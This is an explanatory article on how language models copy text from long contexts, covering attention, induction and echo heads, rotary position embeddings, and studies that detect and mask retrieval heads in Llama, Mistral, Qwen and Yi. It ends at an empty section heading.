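# Retrieval heads: how language models copy from long contexts, and whether the heads that do it are induction heads

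## Attention heads, induction heads and rotary position embeddings

Retrieval heads are attention heads in large language models that find a passage in a long input and copy it into the model's answer. An attention head is a unit in a transformer (the type of neural network behind most current language models) that selects which earlier parts of the text to read from and what to pass on from them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found retrieval heads in four families of openly available models, where they made up roughly 5% of all attention heads, and named them in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*.

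Retrieval heads are the attention heads that fetch the text when a language model correctly quotes a sentence from a long document, say one of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers have known since 2021 about induction heads, which continue a pattern that has already occurred once in the text. Quoting a sentence also means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, so retrieval heads might be induction heads working over a longer distance. They might also be a different kind of head that looks similar on the usual tests. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing how an attention head works, how an induction head differs from related heads, and how a transformer represents the distance between two tokens.

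### What an attention head computes

A transformer keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token of the input. Each layer in turn updates these vectors, and the model uses the last token's final vector to assign a probability to every possible next token. Attention heads are the only units that carry information from one token's vector to another's. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 1,024 of them.

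For every token, a head multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The head compares the query at one position with the keys of the tokens in the context, and passes on the values of the tokens whose keys match. In the models used in *HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each of these vectors has width d = 128.

When the head processes the token at position m, it compares that token's query with the key of every token n up to and including m. The comparison is a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way:

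score(m, n) = q(m) · k(n) / √d

The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, positive numbers that add up to one:

a(m, n) = exp(score(m, n)) / Σ exp(score(m, j)), summed over all j up to m

The head's output at position m is the weighted average of the values, Σ a(m, n) v(n). While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. For long documents, this cache uses a lot of memory.

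The softmax spreads attention over all tokens, so a head needs a higher score to focus on one token in a long input than in a short one. Suppose one token has a high score and all others score zero. To receive half of the attention, that token needs a score of about 6.2 when there are 500 tokens and about 10.8 when there are 50,000. A head that reads one sentence out of a long document must therefore match that sentence strongly and avoid strong matches elsewhere.

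Queries and keys determine which tokens a head reads from. The values, together with a further matrix that feeds the result back into the token's vector, determine what it writes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built their analysis on this division in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, calling the first part the QK circuit and the second the OV circuit. In a model made only of attention layers, the separation is complete, because the output is a linear function of the input tokens once the attention weights from a run are held fixed. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, still start by describing a head's contribution as an attention-weighted sum of value vectors.

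A head's OV matrix determines whether it copies, meaning that its output raises the probability of the token it read. Copying is common, at least in toy models. In a network with a single attention layer, Elhage and colleagues judged 10 of the 12 heads to be copying to a significant degree, using a test on the eigenvalues of the OV matrix that they considered imperfect. The ability to copy therefore does not make a head unusual, and the interesting part of both induction and retrieval is how the head comes to read from the right position.

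### The induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in small transformers with two attention layers. The name refers to inductive reasoning, in this case the inference that if B followed A earlier in the text, B will probably follow A again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and must predict the next word.

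Induction uses two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer, called a previous-token head, attends from each position to the token just before it and adds information identifying that token to the current position's vector.

| Position | Token | Mark left by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | none |
| 2 | cat | The |
| 3 | sat | cat |
| 4 | on | sat |
| 5 | the | on |
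| 6 | mat | the |
| 7 | . | mat |
| 8 | The | . |
| 9 | cat | The |

The induction head is in a later layer. At position 9, it forms its query from the current token, "cat", and its keys from the marks in the right-hand column rather than from the tokens themselves. Only the mark at position 3 matches, so the head attends there and copies the token, "sat", which becomes the likely next word. Once the model has written "sat", the same procedure matches the mark at position 4 and promotes "on", and this continues to the end of the sentence. If the current token has not appeared earlier in the text, the head attends to the first token of the input and has a negligible effect on the output.

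Elhage and colleagues describe the central trick as keys "shifted one token back". A transformer with only one attention layer has no induction heads because the marks must exist before a head can match against them. In principle, one head could instead look up the position number of the earlier "cat", and a later head could then read from that position plus one. This requires position numbers in the token vectors, and Elhage and colleagues note that models with rotary position encoding do not have them there. Nearly all the models in the retrieval-head literature use rotary encoding, so the previous-token route is the one to examine in those models.

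This kind of circuit works just as well on nonsense, whatever A and B are, because it does not store a table of likely word pairs. Elhage and colleagues gave their model a random sequence of tokens three times in a row, and the induction heads still found the right positions.

Tracing circuits through the weights is laborious in large models, so Olsson and colleagues redefined an induction head as any head that does both prefix matching and copying on a repeated sequence of random tokens. In prefix matching, the head attends to the token that would come next if the pattern repeated. In copying, its output raises that token's score. *some common confusion about induction heads*, a LessWrong post, calls this the behavioural definition, as opposed to one based on the mechanism. The tokens are random to rule out other explanations for the attention, since in ordinary prose a head might attend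 to "sat" only because "sat" is a plausible word after "cat".

Under a behavioural definition, a head can count as an induction head without using the two-step circuit. Olsson and colleagues also report that heads fall on a continuum, with a clear subset scoring far above chance.

Olsson and colleagues also suggested that induction heads in large models may match approximately, so that after A′ B′ … A the head promotes something like B′, where A′ only resembles A. The two might be the same word in different languages. If so, an induction head could find a passage from a question that paraphrases it. Whether retrieval heads count as induction heads therefore depends partly on whether the definition includes approximate matching. Induction heads appear abruptly, early in training. The researchers studied 34 transformers, switching off individual heads more than 50,000 times in total. They rated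 their evidence that induction heads drive most learning from context as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for large models.

### Induction scores and echo heads

The usual measurement takes a block of P random tokens and repeats it. From the second copy on, every token has an exact twin P positions earlier, and the token after that twin lies P − 1 positions back. The induction score of a head is the average attention it gives to that token:

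induction score = average of a(m, m − P + 1) over positions m after the first block

A head that always matched perfectly would have a prefix-matching score of 1, according to *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024). The score measures only where the head attends, so copying needs a separate check, although *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) argues that a high score is specific enough to identify induction heads without one. That study used blocks of 50 tokens repeated four times, excluded the most common and the rarest tokens, and averaged the scores over five sequences. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98.

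An echo head attends one position earlier than an induction head, to the earlier occurrence of the current token. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2024) named it in *RazorAttention*, a method for shrinking the KV cache. If the current token is "B" and "B C" has occurred before, an induction head attends to the earlier "C" and an echo head to the earlier "B". The echo score is therefore the average of a(m, m − P).

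Echo heads and induction heads attend to positions only one token apart, but their mechanisms differ more than that suggests. An echo head compares the current token with earlier tokens directly, so it does not need a previous-token head. It also cannot continue a pattern by itself, because copying the token it attends to would produce "B" again. It can, however, bring forward whatever earlier layers have stored at that position.

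Several sources misstate which token an induction head attends to. Olsson and colleagues formally define induction heads as attending to tokens "followed by" the current one, where they should say "preceded by". Tang and colleagues reverse the order in the same way, though their diagram is correct. The LessWrong post on common confusions describes prefix matching as attention to the earlier occurrence of the current token, which is echo behaviour. These errors matter because real models don't all follow one pattern. Ma and colleagues identified retrieval heads in several models and found that those in Llama and Mistral tend to attend to the token just after a match, while those in Qwen2.5 attend to the matching token itself.

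Block length also matters because it sets the distance across which a head must match. Tang and colleagues repeated blocks of around 2,500 tokens, whereas in the study with 50-token blocks the nearest target was only 49 tokens back. A head can score 0.98 on that shorter test and still be useless at 50,000 tokens.

### The needle-in-a-haystack test

Retrieval heads are identified with a different test, called needle-in-a-haystack. The experimenter inserts one short unrelated sentence (the needle) into a long text (the haystack) and asks the model a question that only the needle answers. One of the needles Wu and colleagues use is a recommendation to "eat a sandwich" in San Francisco's Dolores Park on a sunny day. They vary the length of the haystack in 20 steps between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and the depth of the needle in ten steps from the start of the text to its end.

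The needle must be unrelated to the haystack, and the model must not be able to answer the question from memory, so that a correct answer shows the model took the information from the input. Wu and colleagues checked this by hand. The test is still easier than finding information in real documents, where the relevant sentence rarely stands out from its surroundings and often shares few words with the question.

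In the middle of a word-for-word quotation, attention patterns cannot separate retrieval from induction. If the model has just written "eat a" partway through its answer, the next word to copy is "sandwich", which is also the token that follows the earlier "a" in the needle. A head that reads the word about to be copied and a head that performs induction would therefore attend to the same place.

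A 50,000-token document contains "a" many hundreds of times, so a circuit that matched on that token alone would spread its attention over all of them. To find the right one, it would have to match several preceding tokens together. Elhage and colleagues found an early form of this in some two-layer models, where a head attended a little further back than the previous token, presumably so that induction heads could match longer stretches. The start of the answer is harder to explain. If the model opens with "Eat a sandwich" straight after the question, no earlier copy of the preceding text leads to the needle, so strict induction cannot find it. Something must connect the question to the needle by its content.

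### How rotary position embeddings encode distance

The attention score as given so far does not depend on word order. Most current language models add position information through rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*. In *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe RoPE as a core component of transformers in language, vision and 3D work.

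Earlier schemes added a position vector to each token's vector. RoPE leaves the token vectors alone and rotates the queries and keys. It splits a head's d numbers into d/2 pairs and treats each pair as a point on a plane. (Su and colleagues pair neighbouring numbers. Another common layout, which *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes, pairs each number in the first half of the vector with its counterpart in the second half; the mathematics is the same.) For a token at position m, RoPE turns pair i through the angle m·θ(i), where

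θ(i) = b^(−2i/d) radians per token, for i = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

The constant b is the rotary base, which Su and colleagues set to 10,000. Pair 0 turns by one radian, about 57 degrees, with each token, and every later pair turns more slowly than the one before.

Now take the dot product of a query at position m and a key at position n. Within one pair, the dot product of two points equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Rotation does not change the lengths. It changes the angle by m·θ(i) on one side and n·θ(i) on the other, so that only the difference survives:

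score(m, n) = (1/√d) Σ |q(i)| |k(i)| cos((m − n)·θ(i) + φ(i)), summed over all pairs i

Here |q(i)| and |k(i)| are the lengths of the query and key in pair i, and φ(i) is the angle between them before any rotation. The score depends on content through the lengths and φ(i), and on position only through the distance m − n. A head's score is thus a sum of waves in the distance, and training determines the strength of each wave and where it peaks.

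The wavelength of a pair is the number of tokens over which it makes one complete turn:

λ(i) = 2π / θ(i) = 2π · b^(2i/d)

For d = 128, there are 64 pairs. Their wavelengths under the original base and under Llama 3's base of 500,000 are as follows.

| Pair i | Wavelength at base 10,000 (tokens) | Wavelength at base 500,000 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 63 | 167 |
| 32 | 628 | 4,443 |
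| 48 | 6,283 | about 118,000 |
| 63 | about 54,000 | about 2.6 million |

Su and colleagues presented the tendency of RoPE scores to shrink as tokens move apart as a merit, and they derived an upper bound that falls with distance. Such a decay would work against retrieval from far back, but Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, argue that it does not hold generally. It appears when all queries and keys are the same constant vector, which never happens in a trained model. When queries and keys are drawn independently at random, the expected score is zero at every distance. They also prove that for any query and any distance, there is a key whose score is highest at exactly that distance. Whether a head can reach a distant token therefore depends on which pairs it relies on, not on distance alone.

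The two steps of the induction circuit have opposite requirements in this respect. The previous-token head's score must peak at a distance of one, whatever the tokens are. Setting φ(i) = −θ(i) achieves this because every cosine then peaks at m − n = 1. In pair 0, the cosine drops from 1 at the previous token to 0.54 at the tokens on either side of it, and large query and key vectors can magnify this difference into near-total attention to the previous token. Pair 0's cosine repeats roughly every six tokens, so the head needs other fast pairs to cancel the false peaks. The slowest pair does not help because, at base 10,000, its cosine differs between neighbouring tokens by less than one part in a hundred million.

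Barbero and colleagues found this arrangement in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. One of the 16 heads in its first layer attends to the previous token, and it uses the fastest pairs more heavily than most of the others do. The researchers also proved that a rotary head can learn such a pattern to any precision, and that a head with no position encoding cannot learn it.

The matching step should instead give about the same score whether the earlier "cat" is 50 tokens back or 50,000. This favours pairs that barely rotate over that distance. In Gemma 7B, queries and keys are generally largest in the slowest pairs. Barbero and colleagues suspect that these pairs carry meaning, but they don't claim to have proven it.

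Over a long enough distance, even the slowest pair rotates enough to weaken a match. Suppose a head matches tokens through pair 63 at base 10,000, with φ = 0 for a perfect match. The cosine stays above 0.89 across 4,000 tokens, but it falls to zero at about 13,600 tokens, a quarter of a turn, where the match adds nothing to the score. At about 27,000 tokens it is −1, and a perfect match lowers the score. With a base of 500,000, the same pair still has a cosine of 0.99 at 50,000 tokens. Barbero and colleagues prove a general version for a head with a single rotating pair: once the text is long enough, no such head can keep its attention on a given target wherever the target lies. Real heads have many pairs and can distribute the matching across them, so the theorem describes a tendency and does not set a length at which retrieval must fail.

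Methods for extending a model's context often raise the base for this reason. Under the formula for θ(i), a higher base has the most effect on the slow pairs that suit long-range matching and barely changes the fastest pairs, which a previous-token head depends on. Pair 0 turns at one radian per token under any base, but raising the base from 10,000 to 500,000 slows pair 32 by a factor of 7 and pair 63 by a factor of 47.

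## How retrieval heads were found in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Yi

Wu and colleagues published their search for retrieval heads in April 2024. They wanted to know how a model with a long context can quote from any point in its input, and two older copying mechanisms, the induction head and CopyNet, gave them the idea. CopyNet was a 2016 design for recurrent networks, which came before transformers, and it used a single attention mechanism to copy words from the input into the output. Wu and colleagues reasoned that if a few heads account for learning from patterns in the context, a few heads might also account for fetching information from a long document. They presented a revised version of the paper at the ICLR conference in 2025, and several later studies reuse or adapt their detector.

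The study covered eleven models from four families. In the model names below, B stands for billions of parameters and K for thousands of tokens of context length.

| Family | Base model | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-80K (context extension); Llama-2-13B-64K (larger, with context extension) |
| Mistral | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (chat training); Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1 (mixture of experts) |
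| Yi | Yi-6B | Yi-6B-200K (context extension); Yi-34B-200K (larger, with context extension) |
| Qwen | Qwen1.5-14B | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat (chat training) |

A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward blocks in each layer and uses only some of them for each token. Its attention heads work in the usual way.

### How the detector works

The detector runs the needle-in-a-haystack test and records where each head attends while the model writes its answer. Wu and colleagues prepared three sets of question, needle and haystack. They tested each set at 20 input lengths and ten needle depths, for a total of 3 × 20 × 10 = 600 tests per model. The model always writes the most probable next token, so the wording of its answer isn't random.

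Each time the model writes a token, a head gets credit for copying it if two conditions hold:

1. The token belongs to the needle.
2. The input position that receives the head's largest attention weight lies inside the needle and holds that same token.

The retrieval score for one test is the share of the needle that the head copied in this sense:

retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all tokens in the needle

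Suppose the model correctly writes out the needle "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day", with each word counted as one token. The table shows what an invented head does at each of the ten steps.

| Step | Token written | Position with the most attention | Copied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | eat | the first token of the input | no |
| 2 | a | "a" before "sandwich" | yes |
| 3 | sandwich | "sandwich" in the needle | yes |
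| 4 | in | "in" in the needle | yes |
| 5 | Dolores | "Dolores" in the needle | yes |
| 6 | Park | "Park" in the needle | yes |
| 7 | on | "Park" in the needle | no |
| 8 | a | "a" before "sandwich" | yes |
| 9 | sunny | "sunny" in the needle | yes |
| 10 | day | "day" elsewhere in the haystack | no |

The head copied seven of ten tokens, so its score on this test is 0.7. At step 7 it attends to the earlier copy of "Park", the token the model has just written. An echo head always does this and would score close to zero, so the detector does not select it. At step 8 the head attends to the wrong "a", but this still counts as a copy because the rule requires only a matching token somewhere in the needle.

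Nine of the ten tokens follow another token of the needle. A head that only did long-range induction could therefore miss "eat" and still score 0.9.

Wu and colleagues average each head's score over all the tests and call a head a retrieval head if its average exceeds 0.1. They describe this as copying in at least 10% of tests, but a head that copies one token of a ten-token needle in every test also averages 0.1.

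A head would rarely reach this threshold by chance. In a 50,000-token input, a ten-token needle takes up one position in 5,000, and usually only one of its positions holds the token being copied. A more serious limitation is that the score depends only on attention. It does not test whether the head's output, which depends on the OV circuit, makes the copied token more likely. A head could attend to the right token at every step and contribute nothing to the answer, so the masking experiments described below are needed to test whether it contributes.

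The detector needs the attention weights, which fast implementations of attention do not return. According to the code's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Retrieval Head* (2024), the program therefore processes the long input with the fast version and switches to ordinary attention only while the model generates its answer. This allows a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory to handle inputs of 50,000 tokens.

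A few tests are enough to identify the top heads, because their ranking settles after the first few. In Mistral 7B, Wu and colleagues got the same result with 10 needles as with 100. The documentation also recommends a run that uses less compute, with inputs of at most 5,000 tokens. This run still finds some of the strongest heads, so those heads don't work only over extreme distances.

### How many heads pass the threshold

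In every model Wu and colleagues tested, between 45% and 73% of the heads scored zero, meaning they never copied a needle token. Another 25% to 52% scored between zero and 0.1. Only 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, and between 0.1% and 0.8% scored above 0.5. The share above 0.1 stayed within this range even though the models differ widely in size and total number of heads.

Scores fall off quickly even among the retrieval heads. The documentation copied by Ecosyste.ms lists the ten strongest of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B-80K, which has 32 layers of 32 heads.

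| Rank | Layer | Head | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 19 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 11 | 15 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 8 | 26 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 7 | 12 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 17 | 22 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 11 | 2 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 6 | 16 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 19 | 15 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 21 | 30 | 0.40 |

Six heads (0.6% of the total) score above 0.5. A figure caption in the published paper gives "(2.6 + 0.6)%" for this model, but that sum fits the share of heads above 0.1 (about 33 heads), so the caption probably has the wrong threshold. Two heads copy almost the whole needle in an average test, while the tenth-strongest copies less than half of it. The term "retrieval head" therefore covers heads that copy anywhere from a tenth of the needle to nearly all of it.

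Wu and colleagues suggested, but did not test, using these counts to shrink the KV cache. For Llama-2-7B, the cache takes more than 50 GB for 100,000 tokens, compared with less than 1 GB for 2,000. If only one head in twenty reads from far back, a program might discard most of the other heads' distant keys and values.

Researchers have since repeated the count on newer models. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, ran the original detection script, with inputs of up to 5,000 tokens, on models from the Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Olmo-3 series. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, used a simpler detector that checks attention only once, where the answer begins. It measures how often a head's largest attention weight falls anywhere on the needle, whether or not the model then writes that token.

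| Study | Model | Threshold | Heads above it | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Okazaki | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1 | 40 | 3.9% |
| Ma and Okazaki | Qwen3-8B | 0.05 | 79 | 6.9% |
| Bayram | Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 42 | 4.1% |
| Bayram | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1 | 47 | 4.6% |
| Bayram | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1 | 59 | 7.5% |
| Bayram | OLMo-2-7B | 0.1 | 87 | 8.5% |

These percentages are not strictly comparable. To improve long-context performance, Ma and Okazaki trained models to prefer their normal answers to answers generated with the retrieval heads masked. They chose each model's threshold by how well this training worked, so the 79 heads in Qwen3-8B partly reflect a lower threshold. Bayram's counts also vary with input length, from 81 to 95 heads in OLMo-2. Still, under both detectors, only a small minority of heads score highly.

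The size of that minority depends on the model. Ma and Okazaki found the scores more evenly spread in Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B than in Llama-3.1-8B, where a few heads dominate. Masking the top heads should do less damage in a model with a more even spread, because the remaining heads can make up for more of the loss.

### Which heads copy which words

A head can average a retrieval score of 0.4 by copying 40% of every needle, or by copying whole needles in 40% of tests and nothing in the rest. To separate these cases, Wu and colleagues measured each head's activation frequency, the share of tests in which it copies at least one token. Llama-2-7B-80K has 12 heads with an activation frequency of 1, meaning they copied something in every test, and Yi-6B-200K has 36.

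A head only has to copy some of the needle each time to count as constant. Only ten heads in Llama-2-7B-80K score 0.40 or more, so at least two of the 12 constant heads copy less than about 40% of the needle on average. Some heads are active throughout the sentence about San Francisco, while others respond only to a phrase such as "eating a sandwich" or "in Dolores Park". Wu and colleagues concluded that the weaker heads' activation depends on the content and that these heads compensate for one another to some extent.

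In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked this variation by applying the same copying rule at every token of the answer in five models. They used random identifier strings as needles so that no model could have seen them in training. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of about 13 heads copied at each token, with a standard deviation of nearly 8. Over the whole experiment, 238 of the 1,024 heads copied at least once. Which heads copied also changed quickly from one token to the next.

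Lin and colleagues argue from this that no fixed list captures the heads that are active at each step. They compared each step's active heads with the 20 highest-scoring heads overall, using Jaccard similarity (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either). The similarity for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.35. It fell to 0.12 when they enlarged the fixed list to 100 heads, which they take as proof that the active heads do not come from a somewhat larger fixed pool.

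The measured similarities support the opposite conclusion, that the active heads come mostly from the top of the list. With 13 active heads and a list of 100, the similarity cannot exceed 13/100 = 0.13, which it reaches only when every active head is on the list. A measured value of 0.12 means that nearly all of the active heads came from the top 100. By the same arithmetic, roughly eight or nine of the 13 came from the top 20. The active heads do change from word to word, but mostly within about a tenth of the model's heads, and the other heads among the 238 copy only occasionally.

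### The same heads in related models

Further training leaves the retrieval heads mostly where they were. Wu and colleagues listed the retrieval scores of all heads in a base model, listed those of a variant in the same order, and calculated the correlation between the two lists. (They call it a Spearman correlation in one sentence and a Pearson correlation in the next.)

| Base model | Variant | Correlation |
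|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-80K | 0.84 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1 | 0.91 |

The Llama pair is the most informative of the three for long contexts. Llama-2-7B has a context of 4,000 tokens, so its scores presumably come from the shortest inputs, where it can still answer. After its context grew twentyfold, largely the same heads did the copying. Wu and colleagues therefore call retrieval heads intrinsic, meaning that ordinary pretraining on short texts produces them and context extension uses the existing heads over longer distances. A correlation of 0.84 still allows individual heads to have changed, and it doesn't measure how much the extension improved them.

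Wu and colleagues presume that Mixtral's developers built it from a Mistral model, which would explain the figure for Mixtral. The usual method copies the trained model's feed-forward blocks to make the experts and then continues training, so Mixtral's attention heads would have started out identical to the Mistral model's.

*Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) also found few high-scoring heads in two newer mixture-of-experts models, the programming model Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B and its reasoning-focused relative Qwen3-30B-A3B-Think. The pattern of scores is largely the same in both. The depth of retrieval heads varies across model families, however. The strong heads are in the later layers of these Qwen3 models, whereas the ten strongest in Llama-2-7B-80K are between layers 6 and 21 of 32.

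Wu and colleagues found correlations close to zero between families, from −0.022 to 0.044. These correlations don't affect their claim that retrieval heads are universal, by which they mean that every model they tested has a small set of such heads.

The correlation between two models' retrieval scores matches heads by their numbers, which are arbitrary. Suppose someone shuffled the heads within each layer of Llama-2-7B, keeping each head's matrices together. The shuffled model would give exactly the same answers as the original, because a layer adds up its heads' outputs and the order of addition doesn't matter. But head 19 of layer 16 would now be a different head, and the correlation between the two models' retrieval scores would drop to almost zero. Layers can't be shuffled in this way, but because only one or two heads in a layer score high, having high-scoring heads in the same layers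 would raise the correlation only slightly.

Wu and colleagues attribute the low correlations between families to differences in pretraining. But two models trained on the same data from different random starting weights would probably also show low correlations, since nothing in training ties retrieval to a particular head number. The high correlations within a family are meaningful because a variant starts from its base model's weights, so its heads keep the same numbers.

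A fair comparison between model families would first have to match their heads. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) match heads to merge separately trained models. For each layer, they compare the QK and OV circuits of every head in one model with those of every head in the other and choose the pairing with the smallest total difference. Wu and colleagues did not match heads in this way, so their data cannot show whether a strong retrieval head in Llama has a close counterpart in Mistral.

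Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, avoided the numbering problem by comparing the effects of removing heads. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on eight tasks that require extracting facts from companies' annual reports. For each task, they ranked the heads with a detector that focuses on the question, masked the top ones and measured accuracy on all eight tasks. The tasks that failed were partly the same across models, with results in one model explaining 18% to 59% of the variation in another. Which task's heads did the most damage when masked varied much more between models, with only 2% to 15% of the variation in common. The models therefore share some weaknesses, but there is little evidence that they divide the work among heads in the same way.

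### What happens when the heads are masked

High retrieval scores show where heads attend. To test whether the model's answers depend on those heads, Wu and colleagues masked the 20 strongest retrieval heads in Llama-2-7B-80K, about 2% of its heads, and repeated the needle test on inputs of up to 100,000 tokens. The model scored 63.6 on the test, compared with 94.7 when they masked 20 random heads instead.

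"Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality" then masked increasing numbers of heads in Llama-2-7B-80K, Yi-6B-200K and Mixtral-8x7B, starting with the highest-scoring heads and testing with needles not used for detection. With about 50 heads masked, all three models scored below 50 on the needle test. Masking the same number of random heads did far less harm. Only about 33 heads in Llama-2-7B-80K pass the threshold for a retrieval head, so the 50 masked in that model must include some that copy very little.

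The wrong answers fell into three types:

- **Incomplete retrieval.** The model reports only part of the needle, for example "Go to Dolores park on a sunny day" without the sandwich.
- **Hallucination.** The model invents an answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. The retrieval heads then attend mainly to the first tokens of the input, where many heads direct their attention when they find nothing relevant.
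- **Wrong extraction.** The model copies an irrelevant passage from the haystack. This also happens with no heads masked, when the retrieval heads attend to the wrong place.

The first two types appear in sequence. Incomplete answers begin once the heads with scores above 0.4 are masked (roughly the ten heads in the table above for Llama-2-7B-80K). The weaker heads that remain can still copy fragments. As masking continues, invented answers become more common until retrieval fails altogether. The model still writes fluently throughout, though it may give a wrong answer, such as recommending going to the beach.

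Wu and colleagues also examined failures in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with no heads masked. Its retrieval heads were active when it found the needle and partly or wholly inactive when it hallucinated. This is partly true by definition, because a head can count as active only when the model writes a needle token. The attention patterns are better evidence. When the model hallucinated, the heads attended to the start of the input instead of the needle.

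The comparison with random heads shows that the model doesn't fail the test merely because 20 heads are missing. But retrieval heads in Llama-2-7B-80K cluster in the middle layers, while the random heads come from all layers, so part of the difference could reflect the importance of the middle layers. Masking other heads from the same layers would be a stricter control. Masking also doesn't show how retrieval heads find the needle. Wu and colleagues regard them as related to induction heads but distinct from them, yet masking induction heads would cause the same failure if the model used induction to quote long passages.

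Retrieval heads also matter in Jamba, a hybrid model that combines attention with state-space layers, which carry a fixed-size summary of the text forward instead of looking back at each token. Masking Jamba's retrieval heads hurt performance on the needle test more than masking random heads did. The first version of Mistral 7B, in which each token could attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, failed the needle test, while the second version, with full attention, passed. This fits the idea that retrieval heads need access to the entire KV cache, although two releases of a model can differ in other ways too.

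Masking heads has also disrupted retrieval in newer models. For each token of the answer, Lin and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B once, noted which heads copied, masked those heads and ran it again. Retrieval failed in nearly all tests. Masking an equal number of the heads with the highest average scores caused failures only at some lengths and depths. The first procedure has an advantage because it selects heads after observing that they found the right token, and it can pick a new set at every step. Its success still confirms that the copying rule identifies heads the model is using at that moment.

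Bayram hid a random five-character passphrase in inputs of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. With no heads masked, both models tested found it every time. Masking 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, and masking 58 in Qwen2.5-7B reduced it to 0.58. Masking the same number of randomly chosen non-retrieval heads had no effect in either model.

Accuracy means reproducing all five characters, so a model that gets four right scores zero. OLMo-2 may therefore still have had some access to the passphrase when its accuracy collapsed. The scores also can't be compared directly with those of Wu and colleagues, who gave partial credit. Bayram masked a larger share of the heads than they did, used much shorter inputs, and stored the model weights at reduced precision to save memory.

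The fall in Qwen2.5 may have been only partial because the detector missed some of the heads that copy the passphrase, which left them unmasked. When Bayram ranked the heads by a stricter measure of copying, the new set overlapped less with the original one in Qwen2.5 (Jaccard similarity 0.22) than in OLMo-2 (0.47).

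## The case that retrieval heads are induction heads at long range

On this view, a retrieval head is an induction head that still works when the matching text lies tens of thousands of tokens back. Several researchers have assumed this. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* uses InternLM2-20B as one of its two models. The researchers picked it for its high scores on the needle test, which they think mirrors what induction heads do. Tang and colleagues built a working compression method on the same assumption. The definitions of the two kinds of head also give the view considerable support.

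### Copying a needle is almost all induction

The needle consists of tokens k(1) to k(n), at positions s + 1 to s + n of the input. When the model is about to write k(t), the current token is k(t − 1), which it has just written. The earlier copy of that token is at position s + t − 1, so an induction head attends to the next position, s + t. The retrieval detector also counts attention to this position, which holds k(t). This holds for every t from 2 to n. The table shows the positions for "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park", with each word counted as one token.

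| Token to write | Current token | An induction head attends to | The detector gives credit for |
|---|---|---|---|
| eat | end of the question | nothing in the needle | eat |
| a | eat | a | a |
| sandwich | a | sandwich | sandwich |
| in | sandwich | in | in |
| Dolores | in | Dolores | Dolores |
| Park | Dolores | Park | Park |

The two kinds of head differ only in the first row, so a perfect long-range induction head would easily pass Wu and colleagues' threshold.

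The match is less exact when a word occurs twice. In the full needle, "a" is followed once by "sandwich" and once by "sunny", so a head must also match the word before "a" to choose correctly.

The two scores also treat attention differently. The induction score averages the attention weight on the target, while the retrieval score counts how often the target has the largest weight. Suppose a head puts an average weight of w on the induction target while copying a needle, and the target has the largest weight in a share f of the steps. In the other steps some other token has at least as much weight, so the target gets at most one half. Therefore w ≤ f + (1 − f)/2, which gives

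f ≥ 2w − 1

A head that averages 0.98 attention weight on the right token during copying must give that token its largest weight in at least 96% of the steps. But a head that puts only 2% of its attention on the right token, and less on every other token, gets a perfect retrieval score and a very low induction score. The two tests can therefore rank heads differently even if all the heads use the same mechanism.

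Much of this overlap comes from the choice of test. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the retrieval score counts only strict copying and may miss heads that retrieve by meaning. Such a test favours heads that behave like induction heads, even if the model also finds information in other ways.

### The first word of the answer

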